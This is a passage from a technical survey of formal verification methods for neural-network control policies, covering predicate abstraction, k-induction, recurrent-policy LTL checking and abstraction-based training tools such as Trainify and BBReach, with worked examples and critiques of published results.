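An SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, checks whether such a state exists. Without the third condition, this would be ordinary predicate abstraction, which covers everything the system could do under any policy.

As an example, suppose a truck stands in front of a bridge that can bear two crates. It carries x crates on its left side and y on its right, up to three on each. The controller can load a crate on the left, load one on the right, or drive, which leaves x and y unchanged. The truck starts with at most one crate, and a state with more than two is unsafe. A tiny network computes a score for each action, and the controller takes the action with the highest score:

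load left: 0.5 − x − y

load right: x − y

drive: 0.25

This controller is safe. Starting empty, it loads one crate on the left and one on the right, and then it only drives. Starting with one crate on the right, it drives at once. The predicates x + y ≤ 1 and x + y ≤ 2 divide the states (x, y) into three cells:

| Cell | States | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Light: both predicates true | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | loads left, loads right, drives |
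| Full: only x + y ≤ 2 true | (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) | loads right, drives, drives |
| Overloaded: both false | all states with three or more crates | irrelevant, since the violation has already happened |

The solver checks whether loading on the right can lead from "full" to "overloaded" by searching for whole numbers x and y with 1 < x + y ≤ 2 and x + (y + 1) > 2 for which "load right" has the highest score, meaning x − y > 0.5 − x − y and x − y > 0.25. The state (2, 0) is a solution, so the arrow exists. The state (1, 0) likewise gives an arrow for loading on the right from "light" to "full". The abstract graph therefore contains a path from a starting cell to the unsafe cell, although the real controller never overloads the truck.

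### False alarms caused by the network

The 2022 method needed predicates chosen by hand. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, added a refinement loop that finds them. When the loop finds an abstract path to an unsafe cell, it first checks whether the system could perform this sequence of actions at all. This check is fast because it doesn't involve the network. If the system could not perform the sequence, the path is spurious in the classical sense.

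In the truck example, the path passes the first check because starting at (1, 0) and loading twice on the right leads through (1, 1) to (1, 2), which is unsafe. The second check runs the network on the states of this run. The network outputs "load right" at (1, 0) but "drive" at (1, 1), so this controller would not produce the run, although the system allows it. The arrow out of "full" exists only because the controller would load on the right at (2, 0), a state it never reaches.

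Vinzent and colleagues remove such a path in one of two ways. Witness splitting compares the state the run reached, (1, 1), with the witness (2, 0), the state that accounts for the arrow. It adds one predicate for each variable in which they differ, here x < 2 and y > 0. Concretization exclusion ignores the witness and separates (1, 1) from every other state by adding the predicates x ≤ 0, x ≥ 2, y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 2.

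Either method must also track the new predicates back along the path. For each earlier action, the algorithm computes the weakest precondition, which is the condition that must hold before the action for the predicate to hold after it. For y > 0 to hold after loading on the right, y > −1 must hold before it. This is always true in this example, so nothing more is needed.

After witness splitting, (2, 0) has its own cell, and (1, 1) and (0, 2) share another. The controller drives in both cells. The only way to enter (2, 0) from another state is to load on the left at (1, 0), but the controller loads on the right there. No path from the starting states now leads to "overloaded", so the answer is "yes".

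The second check replays only one concrete run. If that run fails, another run with the same actions might still be a real violation. Ruling this out exactly would require a query with one copy of the network per step. Vinzent and colleagues skip this query and refine the partition instead. They prove that the procedure still always ends with a proof or a real violation, because every round splits a cell and the number of states is finite.

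### Blocks, tiles and trucks

The benchmarks are planning problems. In Blocksworld the policy rearranges stacks of four to eight blocks and must not put too many on the table. In the 8-puzzle certain tile positions are unsafe, and in Transport an overloaded truck must not cross a bridge. Moving a block or a tile can fail. The networks have two hidden layers with 16, 32 or 64 neurons each.

A policy can also choose an action that is impossible in the current state. The run then stops and counts as safe if it has not reached an unsafe state. A controller that gets stuck before its truck reaches the bridge therefore passes the safety check. Vinzent and colleagues left checking for stuck policies to future work.

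In 2022, researchers found that running time depends heavily on the number of predicates. With few predicates, each solver query covers a large region of network inputs and takes long, while with many there are far more cells to check. Giving every query to a general-purpose solver was impractical, so they first used Marabou, a solver specialised for ReLU networks, which treats the whole numbers as real numbers. If no real solution exists, there is no arrow between the cells. If Marabou returns a solution such as x = 1.5, the program tries x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2 separately. With many predicates, checking a policy sometimes took less time than checking the system without one, because a fixed policy visits far fewer states.

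In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues tested 27 policies with a time limit of 12 hours each. With witness splitting, their tool proved 14 safe, found violations in six and left seven open. The successful proofs took between 9 seconds and almost 12 hours. All seven open cases have networks with 32 or 64 neurons per layer, so on the larger puzzles even these small networks are near the limit of what the tool can verify. With concretization exclusion instead, the tool solved three fewer cases. A simple search heuristic was responsible for seven of the 20 results. It first explores the cells that most resemble unsafe ones.

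They compared the tool with nuXmv, a general model checker, after translating the networks into its input language. None of nuXmv's algorithms proved any policy safe. On the six unsafe policies, where the violations are only one to four steps long, neither tool was consistently faster. For one 8-puzzle policy, nuXmv found the violation in 17 seconds, while witness splitting took 281 seconds. For one Transport policy, witness splitting took 1.3 seconds and the fastest nuXmv algorithm took 246 seconds. The comparison is good evidence that a verifier should treat the network separately from the rest of the system, but it does not show how the method compares with other verifiers built for neural networks.

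Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, extended the method to actions whose outcomes have known probabilities. The extended method checks whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state can exceed a given bound. A counterexample is now a set of paths whose total probability exceeds the bound, rather than a single path. This allows a new kind of false alarm. For example, one path to an unsafe state may start at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1), each with probability 0.1. Both may be real, but no run can start in both places, so the probabilities do not add up to 0.2. The refinement then separates the two starting states.

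The 2026 tool finished on 16 of 32 policies, bounding the worst-case probability of unsafe behavior to within 0.05. For one four-block policy, this probability is between 0.17 and 0.19. Ten of the 16 policies were unsafe with a probability of at least 0.95. For ten of the 16 unfinished cases, the tool established only that the probability is between 0.1 and 1. Five existing probabilistic model checkers together solved one of the 32 cases.

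### Many decisions in one query

Bounded model checking uses a solver, rather than cells, to search for a run of a given length t that violates the specification. The network makes a decision at every step, so the query contains t copies of it. For a network with n neurons, this raises the worst-case effort from 2ⁿ to 2ᵗⁿ (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021, *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*). In experiments by Vinzent and colleagues (2022), a simple version of this method got no further than four to six steps on Blocksworld in 12 hours.

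Eliyahu and colleagues used a tool called whiRL to apply bounded model checking to three learned controllers for computer networks and data centres. One of them, Aurora, decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. The tool found violations, but it could not prove that a system that runs indefinitely has none. Later that year, *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) added k-induction to get such proofs.

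One specification requires Aurora to eventually raise its sending rate if network conditions stay excellent. For this property, k-induction searches for k consecutive states, starting from any state, reachable or not, in which conditions are excellent and Aurora does not raise the rate. If there is no such sequence, no run can go k steps under excellent conditions without a raise, so the property holds. If there is one, the result is inconclusive, because its first state may be unreachable. The tool then increases k and alternates these searches with ordinary bounded model checking, which looks for real violations.

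Aurora's network has 48 hidden neurons and takes as input three measurements from each of the last ten rate changes. Consecutive states share nine of these ten sets of measurements, which narrows the search considerably. Amir and colleagues proved the property with k = 2 in a few seconds. Proving the opposite property, that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if conditions stay poor, required k = 5 and took about four and a half hours.

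*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) later reported a wrongly encoded property in the published whiRL results for Aurora, and whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake. A solver cannot detect such an error because it checks only the formula it receives, not whether that formula expresses the intended property.

### Policies with memory

Aurora's input includes a fixed window of recent history. A recurrent network instead keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates with every observation, so its action can depend on everything it has seen. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) verifies such policies against LTL formulas, including cases where several agents act in the same environment.

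They treat the hidden state h as part of the state of the loop. One step from the pair (x, h) is

(a, h′) = r(o(x), h)

x′ ∈ τ(x, a)

Here o(x) is what the agent observes, r is the network, and τ returns the set of possible next states of the environment. With several agents, a and h contain the actions and hidden states of all of them. The action depends only on the current pair, so methods for policies without memory also work, but the state is larger. An invariant, for example, must be a set of pairs, because the same physical state can be safe with one memory and unsafe with another.

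Hosseini and colleagues assume that both the networks and the environment are piecewise linear. This makes any formula about a fixed number of steps decidable, such as "within three steps, the lander is upright". The runs of t steps are the solutions of a mixed-integer program whose size grows in proportion to t, and a solver can determine whether any of them violates the formula. The program has to encode the whole formula because checking each step separately would miss that the lander may become upright at different steps in different runs.

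For formulas without a time limit, no algorithm can always give the right answer. A piecewise-linear function can simulate one step of any computer program if the program's memory is stored in the digits of a few real numbers. An algorithm that decided every formula of the form "eventually φ" could then decide whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible.

### Fast bounds and exact equations

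Even for a fixed number of steps, the exact program can take hours to solve. Hosseini and colleagues therefore first try bound propagation through time, which is interval arithmetic applied to x and h together, step after step. If it fails, they use the exact encoding, which they call recursive mixed-integer linear programming. They illustrate the difference with a small recurrent network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a single memory value z:

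y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

z′ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z)

The value z starts at 0, and each step takes new inputs between 0 and 1. The goal is to prove that z is at most 2 after three steps. Bound propagation finds that y₁ is at most 1 and y₂ is at least 0, so it limits z's growth only to 1 per step. This gives a bound of 3 after three steps, so the result is "unknown". But y₁ can never exceed y₂, because x₂ − x₁ is at most x₁ + x₂, so z always stays at 0. The exact encoding proves the claim because it keeps the equations of all three steps, including the relationship between y₁ and y₂.

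The rough bounds are useful even when they don't settle the question. They show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the neuron y₂ is always on and the exact program needs no integer variable for it.

"Exact" refers to the piecewise-linear model. The physical benchmarks contain sines and cosines, which Hosseini and colleagues replace with piecewise-linear approximations. The interval tables of Bacci and colleagues contain every value of the true function. An approximation without an error margin may leave out some of these values, so a proof about it does not necessarily hold for the original equations.

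### Lassos and invariants

Unrolling a fixed number of steps, k, can refute "always φ", and it can prove "eventually φ" if every run reaches φ within k steps. Proving "always φ" or refuting "eventually φ" requires different methods.

To refute "eventually φ", Hosseini and colleagues look for a lasso, a run that avoids φ and returns to an earlier state, so that the loop can repeat forever. With a recurrent policy, the hidden state must also repeat, or the policy might act differently the second time. Many violations have no lasso. For example, a number that starts at 1 and is halved at each step never reaches 0 and never repeats a value.

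The published algorithm for this search contains an error. It computes the set of states that runs avoiding φ can be in after each number of steps, and reports a lasso as soon as two of these sets overlap, but the overlap may come from two different runs. Suppose x starts anywhere between 0 and 10 and decreases by 1 at every step. The sets after zero steps and after one step overlap between 0 and 9, so the algorithm would wrongly refute the true property "x eventually falls below −100". To avoid this, the solver would have to look for a single run that visits the same state twice, which the exact encoding can express. It is unclear whether the program used in the experiments contains the error.

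Proofs of "always φ" use invariants, which can be searched for in two ways. The first grows a set from the initial states, as in the method of Bacci and colleagues. The second starts with all states and computes where they can lead after one step, two steps and so on. If every state reachable after some number of steps satisfies φ, only the earlier steps of runs from the initial states are left to check. An invariant can also refute "eventually φ" by showing that φ is never true.

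| Method | "Always φ" | "Eventually φ" | Inconclusive if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy predicate abstraction | proves and refutes | not covered | time or memory runs out |
| Unrolling k steps | refutes | proves | no violation of "always φ" appears in k steps, or some run has not reached φ by then |
| k-induction | proves | proves | a bad sequence of k steps exists but may start in an unreachable state |
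| Lasso search | neither | refutes | no run that avoids φ repeats a state within the search depth |
| Invariant search | proves | refutes | no suitable invariant turns up |

The entries mean that a method can succeed on some formulas of this type, but not necessarily on all of them. They also assume exact computation. With bound propagation, an apparent violation only means that the result is "unknown".

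### Results for recurrent policies

Hosseini and colleagues allowed 10,000 seconds per check. For cart-pole, they tested whether the cart always stays within 1 of the centre while the pole's angle stays below a limit, using limits from 4.5° to 18°. A policy with one recurrent layer of 16 neurons failed at every limit, and the tool took 2 to 3 seconds to show this. A policy with two such layers passed at every limit, with checks taking 5 to 12 seconds.

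Three of these four proofs are hard to reconcile with the published description. They ended at depth 1 of the search that starts with all states, which, according to the algorithm, means that every state in the state space satisfies the specification. But the stated state space includes carts up to 4.8 from the centre. Even if depth 1 means "after one step", a cart standing still at 4.8 cannot be within 1 of the centre one step later. Either the experiments used narrower ranges than stated, or the proofs are wrong.

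In the pendulum task, the policy must eventually swing the pendulum upright. Bound propagation alone settled none of the twelve cases. The checks took between 32 seconds and three minutes with ten recurrent neurons, and between 36 minutes and almost two hours with twenty. With two layers of ten, three of the four checks ran out of time.

The clearest comparison with earlier methods comes from a simulated lunar lander flying in wind, controlled by a policy with two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. The specification limits the lander's tilt after exactly t steps. An older method, which rewrites the recurrent network as one large network without memory, took over two hours for t = 5 and timed out at t = 6. For t = 10, the exact encoding alone took 23 to 37 minutes, and adding the rough bounds reduced this to between 7 and 9 minutes. That is a speedup of about four times, although Hosseini and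 colleagues describe the gain at larger t as about an order of magnitude.

They also checked teams of two and four agents that have to spread out over a set of landmarks. One formula requires the first agent to keep returning to a landmark, and the other requires it to reach a landmark and stay there, both within time limits. According to the printed results, the agent stays but does not keep returning. This is impossible, because an agent that stays also meets the weaker requirement to keep returning, so the two formulas are probably swapped. The time limits went up to nine steps, and verification time grew almost exponentially with them.

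## Training on abstract states with refinement from counterexamples

Checking a finished network takes much of its effort because the network can choose different actions in neighbouring states. In the truck example, the false alarm occurred because one cell contained both states in which the controller drove and a state in which it loaded another crate. A designer who still controls the training can prevent such mixtures. In Trainify, Jin and colleagues divide the state space into boxes before training and give the network only the box, never the exact state. The network then has to treat all states in a box alike, and a model checker can examine the trained system as a finite graph. If the check fails, the program splits the failing boxes and continues training.

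Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a fixed grid in an earlier version of the method, described in *Learning on Abstract Domains*. The user set the cell width and had to choose a finer grid and train again whenever a proof failed. For cart-pole, they tried to prove that the pole stays within π/15 radians (12°) of upright. The proof failed on three grids, and on a fourth, finer grid the program reached its limit of a million cells without an answer. When they relaxed the requirement to 0.22 radians (12.6°), the controllers trained on two of the first three grids passed. Trainify automates the search for a suitable grid.

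### Boxes as inputs

In a system with n state variables, a cell is a box with a lower and an upper bound for each variable. The network has 2n input neurons, which receive these bounds. For example, a mountain car at position 0.1 with velocity 0.01 might be in the cell with position between 0 and 0.2 and velocity between 0 and 0.02. The network then receives 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.02, as it does for every other state in the cell.

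The simulator still works with exact states. It applies the chosen action to the car's real position and velocity, computes the next state and the reward, and looks up the next cell. Since only the input layer differs from an ordinary network, standard training algorithms need almost no changes. Jin and colleagues use deep Q-networks (DQN) for tasks with finitely many actions and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) for continuous actions.

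On a uniform grid, a program can find a state's cell by division and rounding. After refinement, the cells have different sizes, so Trainify stores them in an R-tree. The leaves of this search tree are the cells, and every inner node stores the smallest rectangle that encloses everything below it. To find a state's cell, the program follows only the branches whose rectangles contain the state. It can also use the tree to list all cells that overlap a given box, which is necessary for verification.

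Using bounds as inputs instead of cell numbers also helps when the program splits a cell. The network keeps its size, and because the bounds of the two halves are close to the old ones, its first choice of action for each half will often resemble its choice for the whole cell.

### Successors without the network

For an ordinary controller π, the successors of a cell c are all the states f(s, π(s)) with s in c. To enclose them, a verifier has to bound the network's output over the whole cell, and these bounds can be very loose. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) traced the errors of the verifier Polar on a system with two state variables. By the fourth step, the error margin for the network's output had grown to ±4.47, while the margin for the dynamics was ±0.46.

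With one action per cell, π(s) is the same number a for every s in c. The program evaluates the network once to get a, then finds the smallest and largest values of each state variable in the successor states f(s, a) over the box. This optimisation problem does not include the network, so the network's size and neuron type do not matter. But in the cruise-control proofs of Bacci and colleagues, every optimisation problem had to encode the whole network.

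Jin and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the cell just described and the action a = 0.001. The new position p + v is between 0 and 0.22. The new velocity is

v′ = v + 0.001 − 0.0025·cos(3p)

On this cell, cos(3p) falls from 1 at p = 0 to about 0.825 at p = 0.2. The smallest new velocity is therefore 0 + 0.001 − 0.0025 = −0.0015, and the largest is 0.02 + 0.001 − 0.00206 ≈ 0.0189.

The published interval for the new velocity runs from −0.0035 to 0.0165. It does not follow from the published formula, but it would result from an action of −0.001 with the cosine held at 1. The upper end is too low, because a car at p = 0.2 with v = 0.02 has velocity 0.0189 one step later.

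The next task is to draw an arrow from the cell to every cell that overlaps the successor box. If the neighbouring cells have the same size, there are four:

| Target cell | Position | Velocity | A real step into it from (p, v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the cell itself | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.02 | (0.1, 0.01) → (0.11, 0.0086) |
| B | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.02 | (0.2, 0.02) → (0.22, 0.0189) |
| C | 0 to 0.2 | −0.02 to 0 | (0, 0) → (0, −0.0015) |
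| D | 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.02 to 0 | (0.2, 0.0005) → (0.2005, −0.0006) |

On this grid, the incorrect interval produces the same four arrows as the correct one. If the grid had a cell boundary at v = 0.0175, the error would remove the arrows into the cells above that boundary, and a missing arrow can hide a violation.

The published test for overlap can also miss a cell that contains the whole successor interval. For each variable, it checks whether one of the two ends of a cell lies inside the successor interval. If the successors have positions between 0.05 and 0.08, a cell from 0 to 0.2 contains all of them, but neither of its ends lies in that interval, so the test finds no overlap. This situation is common after refinement, when small cells border large ones. The correct test checks whether each interval begins before the other ends. R-tree searches normally use this test, so the program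 may be correct despite the error in the printed formula.

Trainify builds the graph outward from an initial cell. It takes a cell from a queue, evaluates the network, computes the successor box, adds the arrows and puts any new cells in the queue. When the queue is empty, the graph contains every cell that a run from the initial cell can enter. This graph is a Kripke structure, and the pyModelChecking library checks the ACTL formulas on it.

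### Splitting and retraining

Training and verification alternate:

1. Train the network on the current cells.
2. Build the graph and check every formula.
3. If all formulas hold, stop.
4. Otherwise, split the cells at which a formula fails, update the R-tree and return to training.

Jin and colleagues split a cell only along the variables that occur in the failed formula. Halving it along all n state variables would produce 2ⁿ pieces, or 4 for mountain car and 4,096 for a drone with 12 state variables. If cell A violates AF(p > 0.45), the formula for reaching the hilltop, the program halves its position range into 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2 and leaves the velocity range unchanged. The speed-limit formula mentions both variables, so a cell that violated it would be split into four.

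Suppose the network still chooses 0.001 in both halves after retraining. From the left half, the car can reach at most p = 0.12 in one step, so this half has no arrows to B or D. The right half keeps both arrows. Splitting has removed some impossible paths, such as a jump from p = 0.05 to a position beyond 0.2.

Unlike the classical CEGAR procedure of Clarke and colleagues, Trainify splits cells at every counterexample, spurious or not. Jin and colleagues accept the extra rounds of training this requires, and they argue that the finer cells also improve the controller's performance.

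The other difference is that the system under verification changes from round to round. In classical CEGAR, every path in the refined graph corresponds to a path in the coarser one, so a formula that holds on all paths of the coarse graph still holds after a split. Retraining removes this guarantee because the network can choose new actions anywhere, even in cells that were not split. A formula proved in one round can therefore fail in the next, so the program has to check all of them again. A genuine violation does not end the procedure, since the next controller may avoid it, and the alternation is not guaranteed to stop.

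*Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (2025) applies a similar loop to battery charging, where the controller sets a new current every 15 seconds. The abstraction has 166 states, and one round of refinement was enough to meet the specification. If the verifier had found more counterexamples, the procedure would have refined only the region that contained them.

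### From the graph back to the car

Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be any run of the real model, and let cₜ be the cell that contains sₜ. The controller applies the one action assigned to cₜ. The next state sₜ₊₁ lies in the successor box of cₜ, because that box contains the successors of every state in the cell. It also lies in cₜ₊₁, so the box and that cell overlap, and the graph has an arrow from cₜ to cₜ₊₁. Every real run therefore follows a path in the graph. This means that the graph simulates the system, so an ACTL formula proved on the graph also holds for the real model.

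The soundness theorem in the Trainify paper covers a different step, in which Jin and colleagues simplify large graphs by merging all cells that differ only in variables the formula does not mention. The theorem states that an ACTL formula true of the merged graph is also true of the original. Jin and colleagues had given a proof for the step from the continuous system to the graph in 2021, for uniform grids. In *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a short 2022 summary of this line of work, Zhang states the simulation property without a proof. The argument above does not require cells of equal size, so it also works after refinement.

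A "yes" from Trainify is a proof only if the computed bounds are correct. Trainify computes them with SciPy, a general library for numerical computing. Jin and colleagues do not name the routine they used or claim that its results are certified. Many numerical optimisers search from a starting point and return the best value they find. For a complicated function, this can be a local maximum below the true one, which makes the successor box too small. In cell A the risk is slight, because both new values increase with p and with v, so the extremes lie at the corners. The cart-pole equations lack this simple structure. Rounding errors can also move a bound slightly inward.

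The way cells are labeled can also hide violations. In 2021, Jin and colleagues counted a proposition as true in a cell only if it is true of every state in the cell. This rule is safe for a proposition such as v > 0.02, but it can fail when the proposition is negated. The speed limit means "not near position 0.2, or faster than 0.02", where "near" means within 0.05. Cell A contains the state (0.18, 0.01), which is near position 0.2 and too slow. But most of A is not near 0.2, so A does not get the label "near". If the model checker treats the missing label as "not near", it accepts A and misses the violation. Giving "not near" its own label avoids the error, as does treating the whole condition as one proposition. The Trainify paper does not specify how cells are labeled.

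Finally, the proof covers only runs from the chosen initial cell. In the 2021 mountain-car experiments, the car started at rest between −0.5001 and −0.5. The starting range in Ivanov and colleagues' task is 2,000 times as wide.

### A sensor error of at most ε

The simulation argument also assumes that the controller always uses the cell the car is really in. With a sensor error of up to ε, a car close to a cell boundary may get the neighbouring cell's action, so the graph needs extra arrows. For every cell c′ within distance ε of a cell c, the program would take the part of c within ε of c′, apply the action of c′ to it, and add arrows from c to all cells that the result overlaps.

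In a cell E with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0.004 to 0.006, the controller pushes right with 0.001. In the cell to the right of E, with positions from 0.2 to 0.4, the controller pushes left with 0.001. With exact readings, a car in E has a velocity between 0.0025 and 0.0049 one step later. If the grid has a velocity boundary at every multiple of 0.002, the car cannot enter a cell with velocities between 0 and 0.002 in that step.

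If the position sensor can be wrong by up to 0.01, a car between 0.19 and 0.2 may appear to be beyond 0.2, and the controller then pushes it left. The car's next velocity is between 0.0009 and 0.0029, and its next position is between 0.194 and 0.206. E therefore needs two more arrows, to the cells on either side of p = 0.2 with velocities from 0 to 0.002.

In 2021, Jin and colleagues included a perturbation by widening each successor box by ε on all sides. This models a disturbance that moves the car itself, after which the controller reads the new state correctly, but it does not cover a misread position. In the example, widening the box by 0.01 in position adds no arrows to cells with lower velocities, so the two extra arrows would still be missing.

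Even this simpler kind of perturbation makes verification much slower. Without it, the graph for mountain car had 1.3 million cells, and checking the speed limit took 19 minutes. With a perturbation of 0.0001 in position, the graph had 3.9 million cells and the check took 62 minutes.

### Loops that no car can follow

Cell A has an arrow to itself because some cars in it are still there one step later. None of them stays for long, because with a push of only 0.001, gravity reduces the velocity by at least 0.00106 per step, and a car that enters at 0.02 is rolling backwards after at most 19 steps. The graph does not record how long a car has been in the cell, so it contains the path A → A → A → …. The car never reaches the top on this path, so the model checker reports that AF(p > 0.45) fails.

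Extra loops of this kind rarely matter for safety properties, since a loop that avoids the bad states is not a violation. For a liveness property, however, a single false loop that avoids the goal prevents a proof. In 2021, such a loop stopped Jin and colleagues from proving that whenever a pendulum's angle is negative or zero, its angular velocity is eventually non-negative. The check failed because the successors of one cell included a cell with negative angular velocity as well as the correct one.

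Splitting cells in position alone cannot remove the loop at A. However narrow the position range becomes, the cell still contains a car at rest, which has the same position one step later, and a car with velocity 0.02, which still has a positive velocity one step later. The successor box combines the first car's position with the second car's velocity and so overlaps the cell. The engine is far too weak for any action to change this. The loop disappears only if the cell's velocity range is narrower than the change in velocity per step.

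Trainify's refinement rule would never make such a split for AF(p > 0.45), because the formula involves only position. A car that starts at rest begins in a cell with this problem. Jin and colleagues nevertheless report proofs of this formula, so their initial grid must already have been fine in velocity, though they do not give its dimensions. In the 2021 experiments, the cells for mountain car measured 0.00001 in position and 0.000001 in velocity.

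Merging cells that differ only in velocity would not work for this formula either. The car has to reverse up the left hill and then return through the same positions. In a graph that records only position, this creates a loop, so the model checker would report that the car might go back and forth forever.

### Six control tasks

Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on mountain car, a pendulum, cart-pole, two small nonlinear systems called B1 and B2, and Tora, a cart on a spring with a rotating arm. For comparison, they trained conventional networks for the same tasks and checked them with Verisig 2.0. The two times in some rows of the table are for a smaller and a larger network.

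| Property | Trainify, time per check | Verisig 2.0 on conventional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car reaches the top | 27 s, 29 s | proved in 46 s, 3,709 s |
| Mountain car keeps its minimum speed near p = 0.2 | 6 s, 7 s | not supported |
| Pendulum stays within 90° | 1 s | not supported |
| Cart and pole stay within limits for n steps | 3,266 s | not supported |
| B1 reaches its target | 89 s, 66 s | proved in 5 s, 28 s |
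| B1 stays in its safe region | 5 s, 4 s | proved in 5 s, 28 s |
| B2 reaches its target | 1 s, 1 s | unknown after 5 s, 55 s |
| B2 stays in its safe region until it reaches the target | 1 s, 2 s | not supported |
| Tora stays in its safe region for n steps | 1,132 s, 1,242 s | proved in 1,271 s, 6,829 s |

Trainify verified all 16 combinations of network and property, and Verisig 2.0 verified eight. Only two of the other eight were inconclusive checks, both for B2, so the comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Jin and colleagues attribute the remaining six to properties that Verisig 2.0 does not support. For the pendulum and cart-pole, the type of network is a more likely reason, because Jin and colleagues used ReLU neurons there, and Tian and colleagues report that Verisig 2.0 cannot handle them.

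The comparison also involves different controllers. Trainify keeps training until its own check succeeds, so 16 out of 16 means that the loop ended in every case, while the conventional networks were trained without this feedback. In simulation, Jin and colleagues found no violations by the Trainify controllers, but both conventional B2 controllers sometimes missed the target and the conventional cart-pole controller broke its limits 12 times.

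Training times differ between properties even for the same task and network size, which suggests that Jin and colleagues trained a separate controller for each property. If so, the results do not show that a single controller makes the car both reach the top and keep its minimum speed.

The times support the claim that network size hardly affects verification. For mountain car, going from 16 to 200 neurons per layer increased Trainify's time from 27 to 29 seconds and Verisig's from 46 seconds to over an hour. But Trainify's verification times are averages per round, and each round also requires training, which took between 6 seconds for B2 and almost 13 minutes for the pendulum. Jin and colleagues do not report the number of rounds, so the total time to get a verified controller is unknown.

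Restricting the network to one action per cell did little to reduce reward. Averaged over 100 episodes, the Trainify controllers did slightly better than the conventional ones in four of ten comparisons, equally well in four and worse in two. Both losses were on B2, where the Trainify controllers scored −29 and −27 and the conventional ones −26 and −24, but those conventional controllers sometimes missed the target.

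Jin and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the states that the controllers receive. They increased its standard deviation in 200 steps and ran 20 repetitions at each level. Rewards fell for all controllers, but over a moderate range of noise they fell more slowly for those trained with Trainify, probably because a slightly wrong reading often falls in the same cell as the true state and leads to the same action. This test is empirical and not part of the proof. It measures average reward, not violations, and the extra arrows for a bounded sensor error would not cover Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit.

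### Boxes that move between cells

The graph also loses information at every step. Cars that enter D from A have positions of at most 0.22 and velocities of at least −0.0015, but the next step in the graph includes successors from anywhere in D, which extends to p = 0.4 and v = −0.02.

Tian and colleagues keep the smaller box. Their tool, BBReach, uses the same kind of controller, with the grid built into the network as an extra layer that rounds each input to the bounds of its cell. Training leaves this layer fixed. To advance a set of boxes by one time step, BBReach does the following:

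1. Cut each box along the cell boundaries it crosses.
2. Evaluate the network on any one state from each piece to get the piece's action.
3. Enclose the successors of each piece in a new box.
4. Merge neighbouring boxes that nearly line up.

Their example uses cells of width 0.1 and a box with x₁ between 0.15 and 0.25 and x₂ between 0.15 and 0.3. Cutting at 0.2 in both directions gives four pieces. One of them has x₁ between 0.15 and 0.2 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.3, and the action there is 0.5. The dynamics are

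dx₁/dt = x₂ − x₁³

dx₂/dt = a

After a time step of 0.1, this piece lies in the box with x₁ between 0.172 and 0.232 and x₂ between 0.25 and 0.35. The new box crosses cell boundaries again, at x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.3. If every piece split into four at every step, there would be over a million boxes after ten steps. Merging boxes prevents this, but it also adds some states that lie between them.

BBReach also fixes the weakness in Trainify's bounds. It computes successors with Ariadne, a tool for systems of differential equations that encloses each solution in a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. The enclosure covers all the time between two decisions, not just the moments when the controller acts. Tian and colleagues prove that the procedure misses no reachable state. But BBReach checks only whether the system reaches a goal region within a given number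 of steps while avoiding the unsafe states, whereas an ACTL model checker can check a wider range of properties.

BBReach verified all 28 cases, which covered seven tasks with four networks each. Polar verified 24 of the corresponding conventional networks, and Verisig 2.0 verified 11. Of the 17 networks that Verisig did not verify, 14 were ReLU networks. For cruise control with six state variables, BBReach took 15 to 18 seconds per network on one core, while Polar took 26 seconds to 11 minutes. Polar was faster on some small networks, including one for B1 where it took 3 seconds and BBReach took 43. Tian and colleagues report speedups over Polar of up to 182 times, but that figure compares BBReach on 20 cores with Polar on one. With one core each, BBReach was about 21 times faster in that case.

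### A linear rule for each cell

A constant action is a crude instruction for a large cell, so a good controller may need many small ones. In 2023, Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, gave each cell a linear rule instead:

a = b + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

The network receives the bounds of the cell and outputs the coefficients b, c₁, …, cₙ. The controller applies this rule to the exact state. The action now varies within the cell, but a verifier needs only the coefficients, which it gets by evaluating the network once. Tian and colleagues turn the rules into a hybrid system that chooses a new action at every time step according to the current cell. They prove that this system behaves exactly like the original controller and analyse it with Flow*, an existing tool for hybrid systems.

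To compare the two designs, they started with a single cell and refined the grid until training reached a preset reward:

| Task | State variables | Cells with linear rules | Cells with constant actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 16 | 254 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 1 | 412 |

Their tool, LinCon, verified all 26 cases in the experiments, while Polar verified 20 and Verisig 2.0 nine. For the quadrotor drone, LinCon computed 15 steps in under 18 minutes, while the other two tools reached their two-hour limit after two steps.

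The quadrotor result is impressive as a proof about a system with 12 variables, but it shows little about verifying neural networks. With a single cell, the network always receives the same input and outputs the same coefficients. The quadrotor has three control inputs with 13 coefficients each, so the verified controller consists of 39 numbers, and any method for linear controllers could have analysed it. The network was used only to find those numbers during training. On B2, where the controller has four cells, the published rules are nearly identical across cells. The coefficient of x₁, for example, varies only between −1.74 and −1.90.

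### Cells from digital circuits

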